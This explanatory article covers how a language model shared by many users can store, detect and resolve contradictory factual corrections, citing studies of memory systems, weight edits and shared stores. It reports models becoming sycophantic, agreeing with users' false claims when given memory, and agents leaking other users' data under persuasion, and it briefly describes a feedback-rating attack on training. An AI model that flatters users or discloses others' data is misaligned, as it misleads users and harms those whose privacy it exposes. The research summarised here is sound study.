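# Handling contradictory factual corrections from many users of one AI model

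## What happens when a user corrects a shared model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies offer each model to many people at once. All of its users draw on the same parameters, the billions of numbers that are set in training and hold the model's factual knowledge, so an error in the parameters can appear in anyone's answers. Users notice errors and object to them. A correction request is a user's demand that the model treat a factual claim as true or false, such as "the museum closed in 2019" or "that is not my date of birth." These requests can conflict, as when one user insists on 1987 and another on 1978, and a single model has to answer both of them and everyone else.

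The usual way of building these models includes no method for settling such a disagreement. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace the gap to training, which uses one "user" role for whoever is typing and a single score for what people want. When several people share a model, developers usually put all their messages into that one role with names attached. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks with several users, including one in which a chief executive and an engineer give incompatible instructions, and the models often failed to prioritize consistently. The experimenters could mark answers right or wrong because they had ranked the users in advance, but people who disagree about a fact have no such ranking.

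Even a correction that nobody disputes can be hard to make. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identified him as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. European Union law gives people a right to have false data about themselves corrected. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused the request, saying that correction was impossible. The company could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. The complaint reached the Irish regulator's complaints unit in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending near the end of that year.

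OpenAI has since developed more of a procedure, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators described in May 2026. The company verifies that the information concerns the person asking, checks that the model outputs it, and then judges the case individually. If the information is false, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. If that fails, the person's name goes on a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about them. OpenAI also has two newer, less drastic measures. It can make the model more likely to search the web when someone asks about that person, and it can block one detail about a public figure while leaving the rest. The regulators accepted that correction is difficult because ChatGPT's answers do not come from "a database of facts that can be easily corrected".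 Blocking also removes the wrong date without supplying the right one.

### Four places a correction can go

A correction can change the model's answers only if it is stored somewhere, and where it is stored largely determines which users' answers change.

| Where it goes | Whose answers change | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The user's own, in that conversation | Until the conversation ends | Retract it, or start a new conversation |
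| One user's saved memory | That user's, in later conversations too | Until the user deletes it or it expires | Edit or delete the entry and its sources |
| A shared store | Those of everyone the store serves | Until someone replaces or deletes it, or it expires | Delete the entry once, for all |
| The model's parameters | Those of everyone who uses the model | Until further training or editing overrides it, or the model's retirement | Subtract a weight edit; for training on feedback there is no clean way |

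A correction typed into a conversation becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can take effect immediately, but it competes with what the model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Longpre and colleagues that models often kept to a memorised fact even when the text they were given contradicted it. Models can also accept false corrections. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which people persuaded chatbots to accept some false claims but not others.

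A correction can outlast the conversation in which a user makes it, because many assistants now carry information forward. ChatGPT can save details that a user asks it to remember, and can also draw on past chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that a user can correct a remembered detail by saying so in the chat or, where the controls exist, by editing the entry. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, or vice versa, so to remove a detail the user has to delete both, along with any file or connected app that holds the same information. The "Don't mention this again" button does not delete the source information. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. To keep a conversation out of later answers, a user can open a temporary chat, which creates no memories unless the user saves it as a regular chat.

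A shared store is a database outside the model's parameters that the model consults when answering any user. Copilot, the programming assistant from the software-hosting site GitHub, has both private and shared memory. A user's preferences apply only to that user, while facts about a repository (one project's code and its history), such as the command that builds the program, are shared with everyone who uses Copilot's memory there. According to GitHub's documentation, only people with write access to the repository can cause Copilot to record such a fact, and each fact cites the code that supports it. Copilot checks the citation against the current code before using the fact. Both kinds of entry expire after 28 days without use. According to the manual for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, deleting a repository fact removes it for everyone, while asking the assistant to forget it only votes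 it down. Users can easily lose track of which memory they are writing to. Since May 2026, the permission prompt has stated whether an entry will be visible only to its author or to all contributors, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

Code is an easy case, though, because the evidence is in the same repository as the claim. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2026) describes FLARE, a system built at Intel that also stores facts about the wider world. FLARE collects users' free-text complaints in batches. A language model turns each complaint into a self-contained statement, so "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" becomes a sentence about who is president of the United States as of 2025. FLARE files the statement under a tidied version of the original question. When someone later asks something similar,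 the system adds the statement to the material the model uses to answer.

In one of their examples, the system was asked which first-time nominee at the 2025 Oscars had become the first American of Dominican descent to win an acting award. It first named Mikey Madison, but with the stored feedback it correctly named Zoe Saldaña. On 30 questions about recent events, FLARE raised the average grade, assigned by another language model, from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. Pelc and colleagues derived those questions from material that already had feedback, so the gain shows that a stored correction can carry over to a new question, but not what happens when the correction is false. When entries conflict, FLARE uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to consolidate them.

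A correction can reach the model's parameters by two routes. The more direct is a weight edit, a calculated change to some of the parameters that alters a particular fact the model states. Developers use edits because retraining a whole model to fix a few facts is too expensive (Sugawara and Okada, 2026). Sugawara and Okada's paper, *FedAlphaEdit*, examines how institutions such as hospitals and financial firms could merge their separate edits into one shared model without showing each other the requests. A long series of edits tends to damage unrelated knowledge, which is one reason to make edits reversible. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that records the numerical change each edit makes so that it can subtract the change later. The prototype accepts plain-language requests from several users and compares each with a knowledge graph, a database of linked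 facts. If a new request contradicts an earlier one, the system removes the earlier edit and applies the new one. This is sensible when the fact itself has changed, but if two users disagree, the choice of the later request is arbitrary.

The other route is training on user feedback. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, so a correction that looks private can end up influencing the parameters. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which users changed a model's behaviour just by writing prompts and rating the answers. A few hundred examples were enough to produce measurable changes, which carried over to ordinary contexts and persisted when honest feedback was mixed in.

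This is the hardest kind of change to reverse. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible, because the model holds no separate copy of what it learned. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company instead blocks unwanted personal information in the output and filters it from future training. The remaining option is to retire the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not build its current models on them.

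### Claims, constraints and coherence

Anyone comparing correction requests must first break them into claims. A claim is a single statement that is either true or false, such as "the film won prize A". A constraint is a logical or factual link between claims that every acceptable answer must respect. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one edit makes Jill the wife of Biden and a later one makes Mike the husband of Jill. Each edit looks fine alone, but a system that stores them as separate facts will miss the conflict. A set of claims is coherent if all of them can be true together under the constraints.

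A user's report is what that user asserts about the disputed claims. It is complete if it settles all of those claims and partial if it leaves some open. A report usually contains much less than the user knows. Hase and colleagues object that the standard edit request contains only a prompt and the desired answer, with no source or supporting evidence, whereas a person who heard the same thing would consider who said it and in what setting.

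Work on weight edits has often treated coherence as the goal. Hase and colleagues connect this with belief revision, the branch of philosophy that asks how a rational agent should take in new information. Its classical theory requires the agent's beliefs to stay logically consistent. Coherence is a reasonable thing to want from a model, but it is different from truth. If the film won only prize A, the set "won A, won B, won both" is coherent, but two of its three claims are false. If the film won both prizes, the set "won A, won B, did not win both" has two true claims out of three even though it is incoherent.

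If every claim in a set is true and the constraints are correct, the set is coherent. An incoherent set must therefore contain at least one false claim, but the incoherence alone is not enough to identify it. There can also be more than one coherent answer. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model that has to accept that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could make both men American, both Canadian, or both citizens of some third country. All of these answers are coherent, so choosing between them requires evidence about the world.

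### Eleven users and two prizes

Suppose eleven users correct the model about the same film. Three say it won prizes A and B, five say it won only A, and three say it won only B. Their reports cover three claims: "won A", "won B" and "won both". The constraint is that "won both" is true exactly when the first two claims are both true (both ↔ (A ∧ B)).

| Users | Won A | Won B | Won both |
|---|---|---|---|
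| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

Three yes-or-no claims allow eight combinations, but the constraint rules out four of them because the answers on A and B determine the third. The remaining four are the three rows of the table and the possibility that the film won neither prize, which nobody reports. All eleven reports are therefore complete and logically consistent. Yet any two users from different rows contradict each other on exactly two claims, and at most one row can be true. The third claim still matters because somebody can ask the model whether the film won both prizes without mentioning either one, and the answer has to fit the other two. The group sizes also need careful interpretation, since five people may have checked five sources or all read the same mistaken web page.

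A provider can handle contradictory corrections in three broad ways. It can keep corrections private, so that each user's corrections change only their own answers. It can use a combining rule, which takes in all the reports and returns one set of claims for everybody. Voting is the obvious candidate, and two formal theories cover the options. Judgment aggregation turns several people's yes-or-no judgments on linked claims into one collective set, while belief merging combines whole sets of beliefs under constraints. Finally, the provider can arbitrate, either ruling on each disputed correction itself or appointing a system to do so. OpenAI does this with personal data, and xAI does it at its online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, where its own model rules on the edits that users suggest.

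Whoever handles the corrections must first check whether they conflict, because two users may have different films in mind, or different years of the same prize. They must then decide whether a correction should apply to one user or to everyone, since a correction for one user needs no agreement from the others. If it should apply to everyone, either the provider decides which answer to use or someone chooses a rule for combining the reports. That rule might give more weight to reliable users, and it must be protected against people who lie or open fake accounts. The result must then be added to a shared store or the model's parameters, and someone must test the model on all three claims.

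## Finding which requests really conflict

People rarely phrase corrections in a form that a program can compare. Of the eleven users writing about the film, one might type "no, it only won A" and another "you forgot B". The messages are often compatible, but someone has to work out what each one asserts before they can tell.

### Turning a complaint into a claim

The usual format is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (the film, won, prize A). Two entries may conflict if they have the same subject and relation but different objects. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial memory service that can store entries as triples.

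Small words are easy to lose in this step. "It only won A" means that the film won A and did not win B. A program that stores only (the film, won, prize A) loses the denial. If it does this to all eleven reports, eight users seem to assert A, six seem to assert B, and nobody seems to deny either. The film then appears to have won both prizes, which eight of the eleven users reject. Each triple therefore needs a yes or no to show whether the user asserts or denies it.

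Extracting claims may be the hardest step to automate. In *LatticeMind*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to track facts about software projects. On projects left out of its training, the model scored a perfect 1.00 at comparing two claims and at deciding how to update the record, but averaged only 0.30 at extracting claims from notes. The extraction score rose to 0.48 when the model chose the subject and relation before filling in the value. A larger model would probably do better, but extraction errors are hard to catch later because the comparison uses the stored record, not the user's own words.

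The handler must also settle which person or thing each user means. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who created the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes a Grokipedia article that combined his life with the baseball career of Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002. According to the article, he spent 19 years in minor-league baseball, hit 20 home runs in one season and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, then attended Arizona State University, founded PolitiFact, won a Pulitzer Prize and taught at Duke University. The article was labelled "fact-checked by Grok", and Grokipedia had a separate article about the journalist.

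Many statements in the combined biography were true of one man or the other. Suppose the journalist asks Grokipedia to remove the baseball career and a White Sox fan asks to keep it. Each is right about the man they have in mind, so splitting the article would satisfy both. A vote would either leave the journalist with a career he never had or erase the ballplayer's, depending on who voted.

The next details to check are the date, place and source of each claim. *Conflicts in Texts*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of asking which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorized first, where the answer depends on the country. The source shows whether several users are relying on the same web page. The question of how much to trust each source arises only if the claims really conflict.

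Finally, the handler lists the constraints. The simplest ones limit how many values a relation can take. For example, a person has one date of birth, but a film can win several prizes. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) has developers declare this for each relation in advance, along with rules for recognizing the same value in two spellings. Mistakes in these constraints can disable the check without anyone noticing. When Margalit and colleagues first tested MemClaw on contradictory statements about where a service was deployed, it skipped the comparison because it did not treat that relation as single-valued.

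Other constraints, like the one on "won both", link different relations. For example, a rule that dead people do not hold teaching posts could have exposed the mix-up between the two Adairs.

### Apparent conflicts and real ones

Once the details are in place, many conflicts disappear. The table gives a pair of requests for each of five kinds.

| Kind | One user | Another user | How to handle it |
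|---|---|---|---|
| Two things with one name | "Jordan played basketball" | "Jordan teaches at a university" | Keep a record for each person |
| Different dates | "The museum is open", written in 2018 | "The museum closed in 2019" | Date both claims |
| Different definitions | "A token is a piece of text" | "A token is a login credential" | Record which sense each user means |
| Taste or value | "It was the best film of the year" | "It was overrated" | Report that opinions differ |
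| Real contradiction | "The film won prize B" | "The film did not win prize B" | Decide which claim to accept |

The example of the two Jordans comes from *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), which warns against letting the better-known Jordan dominate the answer. The two meanings of "token" come from *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), where language specialists use the word one way and system designers the other.

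In the first three rows, both users can be right, so the model can keep both claims and use whichever fits the question. In the fourth, the users differ in opinion, so a vote could show which opinion is more popular, but there is no factual error to correct. Only the last row needs an aggregation rule or a ruling by the provider, because the users mean the same film, prize and year and still disagree. At most one of them is right, and a model that gives everyone a single answer has to choose between them or decline to answer.

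Real contradictions may be a small share of the total. In the dataset published with *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025), experts sorted the Google results for 458 queries by type of conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reports that the sources agreed in 161 cases. In 115 they gave different answers that could all be correct, in another 115 they expressed different opinions or research findings, and in 62 some of them were out of date. Only five cases involved sources that were simply wrong.

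Those numbers probably understate the problem for corrections. The queries came partly from collections built around ambiguous or changing questions, and people who write web pages aren't answering each other the way people who correct a model are. *Conflicts in Texts* also cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. Neither figure measures how often users' corrections contradict each other.

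*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a later statement that reports a real change from one that falsely contradicts a stable fact. The two can look identical in a log. If one user gives a person's birth year as 1987 and another later gives it as 1978, the second claim is not an update, because birth years do not change. The handler therefore needs to know which kinds of facts can change and, for those that can, whether the reported change happened.

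It can also be unclear whether two values describe the same thing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *One Assistant, Many Memories* when they built a test from 50 real group chats that included an AI assistant. Two sums of money in a chat might be rival figures for one budget, or a lodging budget and a ticket price. They took three independent votes on each candidate pair and kept only those with a unanimous yes. A benchmark can discard doubtful pairs, but someone handling corrections would do better to ask the users what they meant.

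### Three requests that clash only together

Even a careful comparison of every pair can miss a conflict. Suppose three users each send a partial report about the film:

- One says that it won prize A.
- Another says that it won prize B.
- The third says that it did not win both.

The first two corrections can both be right if the film won both prizes. The first and third can both be right if it won only A, and the second and third if it won only B. No outcome makes all three right, even though no user has contradicted either of the others individually.

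A program that compares only two claims at a time will miss this. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, includes such a check, which asks a language model to label two claims about the same thing "contradict" or "compatible". The correct label for each pair of the three film reports would be "compatible". Matching addresses does not help either, because "won both" is a different relation from "won".

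He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that the problem is general by showing that, for any number N of at least three, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. For example, if objects A, B and C can each be red or blue, any two of the claims "A and B differ in color", "B and C differ in color" and "A and C differ in color" can be true together, but all three would require a third color.

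Conflicts can involve much larger groups. For example, each switch in a ring might be either up or down, with one claim about each neighboring pair, either that the two match or that they differ. Going around the ring leads back to the first switch, so the claims can all be true only if the number of claimed differences is even. If it is odd, the claims are inconsistent, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. He and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that in the worst case a conflict can depend on every claim.

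They also offer a way to find the claims responsible. A program gives a language model the whole set and asks whether all of it can be true together. If not, the program splits the set in two and tests each half. If one half fails by itself, the program continues searching there. If both halves pass, the conflict must involve claims from each, so the program includes all of one half in every test while it narrows down the other, and then does the reverse. It stops at a group of claims that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. If the model always judges correctly, finding a group of k claims among n takes on the order of k log n questions. Comparing every pair among 100 claims takes 4,950 questions and can still miss a conflict that only arises among three or more claims.

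The method helps most when models discard too many claims if asked directly for the largest consistent subset. On sets of roughly 30 claims built from the fact-checking dataset VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96% of the claims it should have kept when it used the search, compared with 62% when asked directly. But on a second dataset, FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without the search. The planted conflicts in VitaminC were all between pairs of claims, so that result is little evidence of how well the method handles conflicts like the one over the film.

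After finding a conflict, the program deletes as few claims as it can to restore consistency. This is a poor way to settle a factual dispute, because deleting any one of the three film reports would restore consistency, even if that report were true. He and colleagues warn that automatic deletion can suppress valid minority evidence. For correction requests, the useful output is the group of conflicting claims, which the handler can pass to whoever settles the dispute.

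### What shared memories do with a conflict

Several systems described in 2026 look for conflicts in memory shared by many AI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks. The agents write what they learn to a common store, so a false entry by one can mislead the rest. These systems include MemClaw, LatticeMind, StateFuse and the Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT), which comes from *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026).

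| System | Stored with each claim | When it checks | What it does with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemClaw | Writer, scope, status, link to any claim it replaces | Just after writing | Marks the older claim as outdated |
| CRT | Time, evidence, origin, earlier versions | Before saving | Keeps the higher-scoring claim active, or both claims if the scores are close |
| LatticeMind | Time, evidence, status (proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded) | On writing | Prefers stronger evidence and keeps the loser on record |
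| StateFuse | Time, source, evidence, confidence | On reading | Shows the competing values, from which the reader can choose or abstain |

Filtering out duplicates before checking for contradictions can hide real conflicts. Margalit and colleagues gave MemClaw 200 pairs of contradictory statements, and it caught 98 of the conflicts. The conflict check worked in all 90 cases where both statements were stored, marking the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But the duplicate filter runs first, and it had rejected 206 of the 400 statements. Two sentences that place the same service in different regions are almost identical, so the filter can mistake a contradiction for a repeat. It could likewise discard "born in 1978" as a copy of "born in 1987". Some of the rejections came from repetitive test data, and Margalit and colleagues, who include MemClaw's developers, did not separate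 these from contradictions mistaken for repeats. They suggest checking for contradictions first.

When MemClaw does detect a conflict, the newer claim takes precedence. This policy is called last-write-wins, and its simplest form overwrites the older claim without keeping a record of it. It works well when the latest statement is usually right, as it was in the 282 public benchmark questions on which Volkov and colleagues tested it. Last-write-wins answered 97.5% of them correctly, the same number as StateFuse, but it revealed none of the disagreements behind the questions, while StateFuse revealed them all.

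A model that detects a disagreement must still decide what to do about it. When Volkov and colleagues had StateFuse abstain on close conflicts, its accuracy on those questions fell to 64.9%, while confident wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%. Abstaining helped in a different test of 50 simulated tasks, where an agent could verify some facts before acting. Cautious versions that kept the alternatives succeeded every time, while last-write-wins succeeded in 60% of the tasks and acted on a false belief in the rest. A plain list of all the values did as well as StateFuse, so the benefit came from keeping the alternatives and being willing to wait.

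Jlassi and colleagues found a similar trade-off with CRT, which scores each claim on how recent it is, the evidence for it and its writer's record. On 495 questions with conflicting web sources, CRT chose a wrong answer over an available right one four times, compared with 54 times for last-write-wins. But CRT settled only 21% of the questions, compared with 89% for last-write-wins. On a larger synthetic test, CRT made 254 of these errors and settled 58% of cases, while last-write-wins made 777 and settled 97%. CRT made fewer errors partly because it settled fewer cases, but its error rate among settled cases was also lower, at 3.9% against 12.2% on the web questions and 12.7% against 23.3% on the synthetic ones.

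When users disagree about a fact that does not change, last-write-wins is as arbitrary as OneEdit's preference for the later request, and the losing user can resubmit the correction. CRT freezes an entry if its value keeps switching back and forth. StateFuse lets someone withdraw a value wherever it appears, including in copies that arrive later, which would help if many users repeated the same false correction. But this could also block a value that later became true, unless the claim included a date.

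A system can answer more accurately if it compares evidence when it stores a claim, as LatticeMind does. Zhou and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 75 questions with conflicting sources, replacing the sources' names with neutral labels. It answered 97% correctly, compared with 61% for a majority vote among several agents and 63% for one model that read everything. LatticeMind uses a rule-based check, then a language model to settle the remaining conflicts. On 50 questions, removing either one cut accuracy from 96% to 84% or less.

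### Conflicts that disappear before the answer

Keeping both versions helps only if the model takes account of them when it answers. Hu and colleagues studied group chats in which a plan might change several times. One group, for example, moved its departure from May 1 to April 30. They gave GPT-5.6-terra the whole earlier conversation and asked it for help with tasks such as writing a reminder. It scored 0.505 out of 1 when the task depended on one remembered fact, but 0.303 when it involved conflicting ones. Separate memory systems did worse on these tasks. The system that was best at recalling facts scored 0.621 on recall, compared with 0.570 for the model given the full conversation, but only 0.247 on using those facts, compared with the model's 0.431.

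Other tests of group memory had similar results. The best system in GroupMemBench answered 46.0% of questions correctly, and the best scores were 27.1% on facts that had changed and 37.7% on ambiguous terms. GroupMemBench includes only questions that a standard search-based system had failed, so low scores are partly built in. It also reports that existing memory systems tend to overwrite older statements when they should record what each speaker believes, which contributes to the errors. In *SocialMemBench* (2026), four memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18, while a model given the full conversation scored 0.370.

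Dividing work among several agents can hide a conflict even when they have found both sides of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical contradictions in collections of business documents and had AI agents write reports on the risks they found. A single agent flagged 16.2% of the contradictions. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading, the team found both figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for the single agent, but flagged only 13.2%. The reading agents passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had found. The share flagged was highest, at 24.2%, when the lead could choose whether to delegate.

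When one agent on the delegating team had read both figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the contradictions, compared with 22.5% for a single agent working on the same cases. When the figures went to different agents, the team flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. A provider that splits correction requests among several reviewers, human or AI, should therefore group them by subject first.

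## Keeping a correction private or sharing it

When users really do contradict each other, the provider can avoid choosing between them by letting each keep their own version.

### The case for private corrections

If corrections were private in the film example, the five users who say the film won only prize A would get that answer, and the other six would notice no change. No user could alter another's answers, by mistake or on purpose, and the provider would need no rule for combining reports. Shared memory lacks this protection. In *AIM*, Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that labels each memory as private to one user or public to all, and acknowledge that any user can add false public memories.

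Users are the best authority on their own circumstances, such as what they are allergic to or how their team names its files, which no vote or encyclopedia could establish. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, which lets AI agents working for different users share procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. For example, a whole company might share a coding procedure but not one employee's naming convention. On a coding test, four models scored below 3 out of 100 with no memory and between 57 and 77 with the user's own preferences. When the models could also see other users' preferences, labelled as hints, all four scored lower than they did with ShareMem. However, the test covered instructions for writing code, and users have no similar authority over public facts such as which prizes a film won.

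### How systems keep corrections private

The usual method is saved memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude turn past conversations into short statements about the user and add them to the text the model reads at the start of a new conversation. This is simple, but the model has to process the statements every time. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) reduced this processing by selecting at most ten relevant memories per request. With GPT-4o, replies took 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 19.2 when the model received everything about the user, and they were at least as well personalized.

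A per-user store can hold more than fits in a prompt, because the system searches it only when needed. Users' stores can share one database. AIM, for example, keeps everyone's memories in one index and records an owner for each. Searches return only public memories and the asker's own, and the filter runs inside the search, so the model never receives another user's private memories. AIM checks a new private memory for duplicates only against the same user's memories, because a rejected duplicate could otherwise reveal that someone else had saved the same thing. The main overhead is the extra model calls that label new memories and rank search results.

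A provider could also train a small set of extra parameters for each user and load them alongside the shared ones. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, represents the change to a large grid of parameters as the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters, but a change of rank 8 needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The shared parameters stay the same, so a bad correction cannot affect other users unless the system loads the wrong set. However, each correction requires some training, and removing one usually means retraining that user's set, which is a lot of work for a fact that could be saved as one line of text.

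### How private corrections leak

All of these methods depend on knowing who is asking and who owns each memory. Lum and Zhang found that when their system used an agent's identifier instead of the user's, it mixed up users' memories if several trials ran at once. With proper user identifiers, they ran 450 trials in which every memory was private to one agent, and no other agent received any of them. They note that this protection depends on identifying the user correctly.

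A customer-service agent can make the same mistake when two customers match a search. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail test in which agents edited a stranger's account and disclosed its contents if that account came up first in the search. Listing all the matches made both errors less common but revealed the other customer's street name. A safer lookup required the user to give their street and checked it on the server, although anyone who knew the address could still pass.

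A memory can also lose its owner during processing. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a bug in which a user, Alice, wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm, and the program that extracted facts from her note saved the meeting with no owner. The system treated memories without an owner as belonging to everyone. The developers found the bug before it affected any outside users and fixed it with one line of code.

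MemClaw, the commercial memory service discussed earlier, stored the owner's details but did not always check them. When Margalit and colleagues searched for memories that belonged to a different group of agents within the same customer account, about 44% of the searches returned them. When an agent requested a specific memory, the software checked only the customer account, so an agent in any group could read the memory if it had the identifier. The developers fixed this second problem in May 2026, and none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

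Mislabelling is harder to eliminate because it involves judgment. AIM uses a language model to label each memory private or public. On 672 simulated messages from 93 users, the best of five models chose the right label 96.0% of the time and the worst 89.5%. If the model labels a private memory as public, the filter will show it to everyone. This can happen without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes contamination between users of a shared agent that arises from ordinary use.

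*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three defenses against leaks from a pooled store: dividing it by user, filtering searches by owner, and checking ownership again before the results reach the model. In experiments with synthetic users, each one could block the leak. A careful provider would use at least two, since the bugs in MemClaw and *Entity-Collision* would each have let data leak from a system with only one check.

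Telling the model to keep secrets is a weaker defense than filtering out the data before the model sees it, because a filter does not depend on the model's judgment. Yang and colleagues tested models serving several users by asking them to protect information such as salaries from unauthorized users who tried to persuade them to give access. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 on privacy, but only 60.4 on helping people who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 on privacy and 92.9 on helping authorized users.

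### Different answers to the same question

Even if nothing leaks, private corrections leave the dispute unresolved. The three groups would get three different answers about the film, and at most one would be right. If the film won only prize A, five of the eleven users would get the right answer. Three would if it won only prize B or both prizes, and none would if it won neither. Everyone else who uses the model would keep getting its original answer, even if one of the groups had found a real error.

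A private correction can also conflict with the model's other answers to the same user. Suppose the model's parameters contain the claim that the film won both prizes. A user who thinks it won only B writes "it won B", and the system saves only that. If the user then asks about prize A, the model will answer that the film won it, because nothing in the saved memory contradicts that. Even if the system does save that the film didn't win A, the user might later ask for a list of films that won both prizes. The search for relevant memories could easily miss an entry about one film, and the model would then include it in the list.

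### Does memory make models agree with false claims?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether saved memory makes it worse. For each of 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, they had a language model invent a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which a user expressed the misconception. Finally, the researchers asked a model the original question, giving it either the whole conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it. They measured how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

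| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched on science and medicine | Switched on moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The science and medical questions are the better guide to factual corrections. On those, the memory systems roughly tripled the rate of switching, but from a very low starting point. GPT-5.2 switched 1.3% of the time even when the researchers repeated the question with no context.

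Part of the problem was that the notes tended to record the user's view without the assistant's objections. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 switched on about 42% of the moral dilemmas when the assistant had criticized the user's view and 44% when the assistant had supported it. The rate fell to 7% when the user had accepted the criticism. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, switching fell from 4.3% to 1.3% on science and from 41.0% to 12.8% on the dilemmas.

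Memory also helped users who were right. When the user had expressed a true belief, the notes led the model to correct about 40% of the science answers it had initially got wrong, so a true correction saved this way still failed to change the answer more than half the time. True claims changed wrong answers about ten times as often as false claims changed right ones. This comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because it was probably less certain about the questions it had got wrong.

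Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher rates of sycophancy. They gave 18 models sets of saved memories and 200 questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on about 97% of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. But they used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any of three answers was bad. The results show that saved beliefs can sway almost any model, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

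A model may agree with a user more readily just because it has information about them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement with doubtful claims, some factual and others about morals or the users themselves. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. When a long conversation about science and coding separated the profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context.

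These experiments all used invented users, but for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, averaging 90 queries each. They asked models for personal advice with and without a memory profile based on those conversations. With the profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Advice can't be checked against an answer key, so the study is better evidence about flattery than about false facts.

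Showing the model fewer memories can reduce sycophancy, but it also removes useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. The strictest setting reduced the sycophancy rate from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate at which models failed to make full use of helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

### When one user outranks another

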